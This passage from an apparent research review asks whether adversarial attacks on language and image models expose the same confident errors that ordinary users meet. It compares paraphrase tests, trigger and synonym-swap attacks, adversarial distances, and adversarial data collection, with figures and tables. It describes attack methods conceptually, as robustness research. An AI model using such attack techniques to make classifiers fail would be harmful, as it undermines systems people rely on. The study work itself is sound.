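Kim and colleagues warn that the labels depend on which paraphrases they try. An extra paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because one correct answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion. If a model has a 13% chance of being right on each paraphrase, and the chances are independent, ten paraphrases will all fail about 25% of the time ($0.87^{10}$). With 30 paraphrases, that falls to about 2%. The measured share of confabulations is therefore an upper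 limit on the share of errors that rewording can't correct. Kim and colleagues still consider about ten paraphrases sufficient in practice, since the resulting labels mostly agreed with those from 30.

The labels did predict which remedies worked. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, seven of which rely on estimates of uncertainty. Those seven corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend trying a few rewordings before using a search system.

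This result doesn't seem circular, even though the definition of a semantic illusion already requires that the model can get the answer right. The methods saw only the original question, and the gap also appeared for methods that don't use paraphrases. The evidence is limited to two fairly small models.

Signals from inside the model detected confabulations better than anything in its wording did, but they also have limits. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that for one type of hallucination, the internal states largely overlap with those behind correct answers, so the standard detectors fail.

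### Certain and wrong about a known fact

A model can also be confidently wrong about something that it gets right when asked plainly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They put text in front of each question, kept the cases where the answer became wrong, and checked whether the model's certainty in the wrong answer was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

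One of the added texts sounds like a child asking for help with a big school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a hard test and only need to pass, and it contains a few spelling mistakes.

Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors were above the threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Training a model to follow instructions made this worse. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in its instruction-trained version. Results for Gemma 2 suggest that using a larger model doesn't help, since the 27-billion-parameter version was at least as certain in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one.

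For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the two added texts produced the same high-certainty errors more often than chance would explain. Of all such errors found with either text, 27% appeared with both, compared with under 4% for errors picked at random.

The Alice and Bob text is a questionable test, however. It says that Alice is the smarter of the two, that most students get at most three of the four questions right, and that Bob will answer, so a model that gives a wrong answer might be imitating a mediocre student. The child's request doesn't have this problem, and real users write requests like it.

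Unlike with stable errors, asking the plain question exposes the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, but the model's confidence does not reveal them. They tried three rules for refusing to answer when confidence is low, and all three missed a substantial share of these errors. *HACK* (2025) similarly reports that some remedies do well on average but fail disproportionately on errors that a model makes with certainty despite knowing the answer.

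Other errors leave more evidence that the model had learned the answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters and reports that 16% to 47% of the instruction-trained models' hallucinations occurred when the correct answer had substantial probability. That share rose with model size.

### Confident predictions on scrambled or reduced text

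Researchers first studied overstability in its most extreme form, by destroying a text's meaning and checking whether the model's prediction changed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from a question one at a time, each time choosing a word that had little effect on the model's output, and stopped before the prediction changed.

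One SQuAD passage says that Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Deleting every word of the question except "did" left the answer unchanged and raised the confidence to 0.91. Across SQuAD, such deletions shortened the questions to an average of 2.3 words. People scored an F1 of 31.7 on the shortened questions, compared with 80.6 on the full ones.

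Like the bare "Who?" that Wallace and colleagues tried, "did" has no correct answer, so the model's reply is not strictly an error. The search also looked for deletions that the model would ignore, so it doesn't show how often models ignore words in general. But some of the intermediate steps reveal a weakness that could affect normal questions. One passage says where the Panthers and the Broncos each practised before the Super Bowl. When the question was about the Broncos, the search removed "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. A model that relies so little on the team's name might well give the Broncos' practice ground when someone asks about the Panthers.

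To repair this, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}\mathbb{H}\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to normal inputs $x$. The second rewards high entropy $\mathbb{H}$ on reduced inputs $\tilde x$, meaning probability spread evenly over the possible answers. λ sets the balance between the two sums. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed, and the search could now shorten SQuAD questions only to an average of 5.0 words.

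Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, scrambled the order of the words in sentences without removing any. When they sorted the words of each MultiNLI hypothesis alphabetically, RoBERTa made the same prediction as before for 79% of the examples, with an average confidence of about 95%. Crowdworkers judged 94% of the sorted sentences to be meaningless. Models trained only on scrambled sentences did nearly as well on normal sentences as models trained normally.

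This is weaker evidence of confident error than it looks, because scrambled text keeps much of its information. A reader can still guess that a review containing "won't", "much", "enhance" and "franchise" is negative. Current models can also use such text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), DeepSeek V3.1 gave the right final answer to 90% of competition mathematics problems after reading worked solutions with all the words shuffled, far more than without the solutions. A model that keeps its prediction on a scrambled sentence may therefore be making a good guess, but its 95% confidence is still a problem.

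### Familiar puzzles with new answers

Newer tests avoid this difficulty by changing a question into another meaningful question with a different answer. Fascendini and colleagues gave 30 riddles and an altered version of each to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
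| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from answering as if the original trick were still there. Memorization of the original riddles seems to be the cause. Fascendini and colleagues tested for it by giving the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

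Some altered riddles, such as "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?", have no single obvious answer, but the graders accepted any answer that made sense. A more serious limitation is that none of the models used extended reasoning, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest drop.

Studies of earlier reasoning models suggest that longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent these errors. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that scores fell by more than half on average when school-level problems were changed subtly, and that long reasoning didn't seem to help. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), the classic puzzle about breeding rabbits starts with a permanently infertile pair. A non-reasoning model correctly answered that the population would stay the same, but a reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the usual Fibonacci numbers.

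Failure rates from such tests need careful interpretation, because some designers keep only the puzzles that models get wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) told people writing "unpuzzles" to check that large models still gave the old answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. To avoid counting valid answers as failures, they reworded any variant for which a model found a valid answer they had not intended. Models that were almost perfect on the original puzzles still did much worse on the variants, often confidently repeating the memorised solution.

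Overstability can even improve a model's results on a paraphrase test. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered 50 well-known programming problems and gave them to six models. When most of a problem's text was missing but its name remained, the models still solved the original problem 85% of the time on average. When an edit changed the task by reversing a key word, they adapted only 54% of the time. Hiding the name made them less likely to fall back on the original solution. Recognising a problem helped the models solve it despite missing text, but also made them more likely to miss changes to the task.

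A developer who counts only flipped answers would see the protection but miss the drawback. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) therefore tests for both. It expands 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests. Some keep the problem's meaning, so the answer should stay the same, while others make the problem impossible to solve. A model that gives the same answer to every version of a problem will fail the unsolvable ones.

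## Are attackers' errors the same as users' errors?

A developer can learn from an attack how a model fails ordinary users only if the errors it causes resemble the errors those users encounter. The two could be alike in four ways: the model may be just as confident in both, both may fall in the same blind spots, users may send the sort of input that the attack found, and a repair for one may fix the other. They can be alike in one of these ways and differ in the rest.

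### Was the model confident?

Nobody outside the research teams can tell whether the errors caused by the main attacks of 2018 and 2019 are the same as users' errors. Ribeiro and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues counted changed predictions but did not report how confident the models were in their new answers. In the attack that used the word "nobody", one model labelled 99.43% of entailed hypotheses "contradiction", but because there were three labels, its confidence could have been as low as 0.34.

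So neither paper shows that its adversarial examples are confident errors. The search for triggers continues to favor those that make the wrong label more probable even after the prediction has flipped, whereas TextFooler and the search for SEAs stop at that point. This suggests that triggers cause more confident errors than rewrites do, and the low confidence that Morris and colleagues printed for most of their TextFooler examples is consistent with this.

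A model's confidence also affects whether an attack works. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that extremely confident text classifiers appear to resist attacks because their confidence disrupts the search for adversarial examples. Most of the apparent robustness disappears after simple calibration.

TextFooler shows how this could happen, since it ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the correct label's probability. Suppose a classifier's two scores for one review differ by 4, and deleting the key word reduces the difference to 2. On another review, the classifier scores the wrong label 0.3 higher than the correct one. Suppose also that all the scores are multiplied by ten.

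| | Normal scores | Scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the correct prediction | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Fall when the key word goes | 0.101 | 0.000000002 |
| Confidence in the wrong prediction | 0.574 | 0.953 |

With the larger scores, the attack can hardly identify which word matters. The predictions don't change, so users see the same errors, but the model now makes some of them with high confidence instead of low. Lippmann and colleagues' repair had roughly the opposite effect. It made the model much less confident in its wrong answers, but attacks still succeeded almost as often. A developer who counts successful attacks could therefore see an improvement when confident errors have increased, or overlook a decrease in them.

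### Do the errors lie in the same place?

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* tests this fairly directly by using attacks to find errors on unaltered images. It builds on Stock and Cissé (2017), who looked at the images that needed the least change to fool a classifier and found that it confidently mistook street lights against a blue sky for traffic lights.

The difficulty is that unsure predictions are easy to change anyway. The method therefore compares each image with others of similar confidence. For an image $x$ and a classifier $M$ with confidence $\hat p_x$, the *adversarial distance* is

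$$\mathrm{AdvDist}(x)=\mathrm{MAE}\big(x,A(M,x)\big)-F(\hat p_x)$$

$A(M,x)$ is an altered version of the image that receives a different label. The attack starts from an image that already has a different label, such as one with heavy noise, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping the label different. MAE is the average change per pixel. $F$ is the change that images at that confidence usually need, which the researchers estimate by fitting a curve to the whole dataset.

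Suppose a classifier labels two pictures "cat" with confidence 0.95, and it takes an average change of 4 units to flip the label of a picture at that confidence. The first picture's label flips after a change of 1 unit, so its adversarial distance is −3. The second takes 5 units, so its distance is +1. In this search, a person checks the first picture before the second.

If that picture actually shows a dog, the attack has corrected the classifier by changing its answer from "cat" to "dog". The proposed explanation is that the classifier relied on a clue that a small change can break, such as pale fur, although the picture also contained better evidence, such as a dark nose.

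The study used three sets of pictures and created the errors in a different way for each.

| Pictures | Label searched | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 cats and dogs | Cat | Training data lacks black cats |
| 202,599 faces | Male | Training in colour, testing in grey |
| About 37,000 items of footwear | Not a shoe | Training for three times as long as necessary |

Each of 1,000 trials used 2,000 random test pictures with confidence above 0.65 and allowed 50 checks. The score was Maurer and Bennette's ratio of errors found to errors expected from the classifier's confidence. On the cats and dogs, the adversarial search found four times as many errors as expected after 20 checks and more than twice as many after 50, while random search found almost exactly the expected number. The adversarial search also had the highest ratio on the other two datasets, although random search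 reached a ratio of nearly two on the faces, where the classifier was badly overconfident.

The model was about as confident on the pictures the method chose as on a random sample, so the method did not succeed by picking unsure predictions. The first six errors it found among the cats and dogs were mostly dogs with pale fur or on a pale background, much like Lakkaraju and colleagues' white dogs. An attack thus led the researchers to a natural blind spot, though one they had planted. The falling ratio suggests that the method finds only some of the errors, since many others are no easier to disturb than correct predictions.

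The evidence for text is much weaker. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other data, including sentences about films that a classifier labelled as subjective or objective. It reduced each sentence to ten numbers calculated from its words, and the attack changed those numbers. The altered numbers may not correspond to any sentence, so this was not an attack on text in the usual sense.

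On these sentences, the search found about as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied, while random search and three other methods found fewer. The classifier was hardly overconfident on the label the methods searched, so there may have been few unexpected errors to find. On a set of speech sounds, where the classifier was more overconfident, the same search found about twice the expected number. A fairer test on text would count the synonym replacements an attack needs to change each text's label, compare that count with the counts for other texts at the same confidence, and check the texts that needed unusually few.

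### Errors in noise

A second line of work on images concerns why adversarial examples exist. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples follow from the errors classifiers make on randomly noisy images.

Take an image $x_0$ and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ pixel values. Suppose the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The distance to the nearest error is then

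$$d(x_0,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $E$ is the set of errors and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The noise moves the image in thousands of directions at once, but only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Along that direction, the noise exceeds $2.33\sigma$ one time in a hundred. If 1% of the copies are wrong at $\sigma=0.1$, the boundary must be about 0.23 away.

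A typical noisy copy is much farther from the original, at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt n$, or about 5.5 for a small colour image with 3,072 values. A 1% error rate among these copies therefore implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original, which an attacker can find by moving only in the harmful direction. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that noise did much less damage than a targeted change.

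Most of the test images that Ford and colleagues examined came close to the prediction, even though the boundary of a real network isn't flat. In one example, the classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the estimate for a single label can be far higher than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

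Ford and colleagues plotted slices through the space of images and found that the error reached by adding noise lay in the same connected region as the error found by the attack. This is evidence against the idea that attacks on images exploit isolated pockets of error. It doesn't yet connect the errors attacks find to ordinary errors, because heavy random noise is also unusual in photographs.

The argument only partly carries over to text. It depends on being able to change an input by any amount in any direction, but a sentence can't be changed a tenth of the way from "movie" to "film". Ford and colleagues also assume that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged, which is often false for random edits to a sentence, such as replacing "kid" with "girl".

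A similar argument does hold for paraphrases, but it relies on counting instead of geometry. Suppose 1% of the acceptable rewordings of a question cause an error. A user who picks one at random has a 1% chance of getting an error. An attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one ($1-0.99^{300}$), if the outcomes are independent. Both run into the same errors, and the attacker's success mostly reflects the number of attempts. This argument doesn't cover "zoning tapping fiennes", because that phrase isn't a paraphrase.

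Natural and adversarial errors on images also both tend to be unstable. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) reports that a correctly classified image tends to keep its label when it is mirrored or shifted slightly, whereas the predictions for misclassified images of both kinds tend to vary a lot. The paper uses this difference to detect both kinds of error with one method. The nearest equivalent for text is to reword the input, which would miss every error that persists when the wording changes.

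For text models, the best evidence that attackers' and users' errors come from the same flaws is still the SEARs and the SNLI triggers. Some SEARs work because certain questions were missing from the training data, and the SNLI triggers exploit dataset artifacts. Both flaws also affect inputs that no attacker has touched. Nobody has traced a comparable cause for most of the nonsense strings.

### Would anyone send such an input?

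An attack can expose a real weakness in a model through an input that no ordinary user would send. Ribeiro and colleagues consider adversarial noise in images more a security concern than a bug because they don't expect it to occur outside targeted attacks. They say much the same about attacks that deliberately scramble, misspell or remove words. That seems too strict for misspellings, which people make all the time, though rarely in the most damaging place.

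In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) tried to find more realistic inputs that read naturally. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, the method represents an input as a point in the internal space of a generative network and looks for nearby points whose generated text fools the model. This text isn't guaranteed to have the same meaning as the original input.

Gilmer and colleagues set a different test, arguing that anyone who studies an attack for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of a setting in which somebody might use it. This test concerns the attacker's motives, not how often the input occurs. A spammer may have good reason to send a string that no customer would ever type, and that attack matters for security even if we learn nothing from it about ordinary use.

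Paraphrases are much more plausible as everyday inputs. People do write "What's", "colour" and "??", and Ribeiro and colleagues present SEAs as a way to find problems that happen in the real world. But they took their questions and reviews from datasets, so they could not measure how often users of a deployed model write such variants.

Even attacks written by people may not resemble reviews that users write unprompted, because the attackers swap words until a classifier fails. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared word swaps made by people and by programs under similar constraints. The two were comparable in naturalness and grammar, although people introduced fewer grammatical errors than most of the programs.

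Some images also fool a classifier without any attacker. Researchers sometimes call these natural adversarial examples, which stretches the term, since nobody designed them to cause errors. The street lights are one case. Ford and colleagues give another, in which saving noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 57% to 10%. The classifier labelled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and its compressed copy "submarine" with 52%, though people can hardly see the difference between the two.

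Compression is the closest of these to a contraction like "What's", because it is routine and almost invisible but can still change the model's answer. The submarine example also shows that an everyday change can flip the answer without producing a confident error.

To find out how much an error matters to users, a developer has to multiply how often an input occurs by how often it causes an error. The calculation below uses invented figures for a million messages.

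| Input | Messages that contain it | Share that go wrong because of it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense trigger | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| The spelling "colour" | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
| An irrelevant detail | 100,000 | 1.5% | 1,500 |

The strongest attack causes no errors for users, and the weakest causes the most. Attack studies usually estimate the third column. Estimating the second column requires a sample of real messages, which service operators have but outside researchers usually don't.

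### Does repairing one repair the other?

If attackers and users trigger the same weaknesses in a model, training it on text produced by attacks should also reduce its errors on ordinary text. There is little sign of this so far. Ribeiro and colleagues' repair hardly changed the error on normal validation data, and accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly in most of Lippmann and colleagues' experiments.

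However, an unchanged score on normal data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the image questions used for validation came from the same collection as the training questions. If hardly anyone in that collection wrote "colour", a repair could help every British user without changing the validation score. Data from a different source would provide a better test.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test. In adversarial data collection, people try to write new examples that make a model fail, and the model answers them live. This resembles Beat the Machine, but the aim is to produce training data.

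Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool either a BERT model or an ELECTRA model, or to write ordinary questions with no model present. Everyone worked from the same pool of Wikipedia passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. Those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so fooling it all five times doubled their pay.

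The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions on each passage. One set contained only questions that had fooled BERT, another a random sample of the attempts to fool it, successful or not, and the third ordinary questions. The table shows how often a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

| Test questions | Trained on successful attacks | Trained on attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
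|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacks on BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| Earlier attacks on RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP, also collected adversarially | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions but usually hurt their performance elsewhere. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. Adding the original 23,100 training questions to each set reduced the disadvantage of adversarial training on some datasets but did not remove it.

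Because workers were randomly assigned to write one kind of question or the other, the difference must come from the way the questions were collected. The workers seem to have learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. In a test portion of about 1,130 questions, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 that fooled BERT. The attacks also needed numerical reasoning more often. The training data for a model trained on the attacks therefore had many examples targeting a few weaknesses and fewer examples of everything else.

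This also helps to explain why the random sample of attempts, which was closer to the ordinary mix of questions, usually made better training data than the successful attacks. The result shows that a set of attacks is a poor substitute for a set of ordinary questions. It does not prove that the successful attacks lay outside natural blind spots, because they may have exposed real weaknesses but made up too much of the training set.

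Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, had more success with the narrower aim of using a small collection of human attacks to protect a classifier against later ones. They trained a language model to imitate the attacks and generate more. In one example, it combined a statement about the population of Nassau County with another about a resort called Crystal Mountain to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

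They tested this on ANLI, a natural language inference dataset that people wrote over several rounds, each time trying to fool the current model. The baseline classifier had trained on the human attacks from the first round.

| Test set | Human attacks only | Human and imitated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, current round | 44.1% | 50.1% |
| ANLI, next round | 32.5% | 43.4% |
| ANLI, the round after | 29.4% | 40.2% |

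On hate speech, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect rose from 0.76 to 0.84 for current attacks, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 for a later round. Training on synthetic attacks that were not modeled on human examples made the classifiers less robust to attacks written by people. Repairs based on programs such as TextFooler can therefore improve a classifier against the program's edits while making it worse against a person's.

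All these test sets consist of human attacks, so the gains show that a repair can carry over from one group of attackers to another, but not whether ordinary users would meet fewer errors. The later attackers wrote their examples against other models, and might have found new weaknesses if they had attacked the repaired classifiers.

Adversarial training can reduce some of an image classifier's ordinary errors and increase others. Ford and colleagues found that training on adversarial images improved accuracy under random noise and blur, as their geometric argument predicts. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely altered contrast, and performance also got worse in fog, which tests on noise alone would have missed.

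### The cases compared

The table sets the main cases against the four questions. "Not reported" refers to the studies discussed here.

| Case | Was the model confident? | Same place as natural errors? | Would users send it? | Does repair help elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase rules | Not reported | Yes for "Which" and probably for "colour", which reflect gaps in the training data | Yes | Unclear: normal error hardly changed, but the normal data had the same gaps |
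| One-word triggers on SNLI | Not reported | Probably, since unaltered examples with misleading clues also cause errors | The words are common, but not in that position | Not reported |
| Nonsense triggers and suffixes | Sometimes, as with Jev | Little sign of it | Almost never | Not reported |
| Synonym swaps and misspellings | Sometimes, but often below 0.65 in the few TextFooler cases printed | Unclear, because the attack caused most of BERT's confident errors | Typos often, odd synonyms rarely | Little sign of it: accuracy on unaltered text usually fell slightly |
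| Questions written to fool a model | Not reported | Partly, with some weaknesses heavily over-represented | Many of them, but in a different mix | Yes against other attackers, usually no on outside datasets |
| Ordinary rewordings | Not reported | Yes, since nobody selected them for causing errors | Yes | Asking the model to paraphrase first mostly added wrong answers |
| Irrelevant sentences | Not reported, but models rated the altered economics problems as easier | Probably | Often, in some form | Mixed |
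| Stable errors | Often, and confidence gives little warning | Yes, with no attack involved | Yes | Supplying a missing definition fixes many, but rewording can't |
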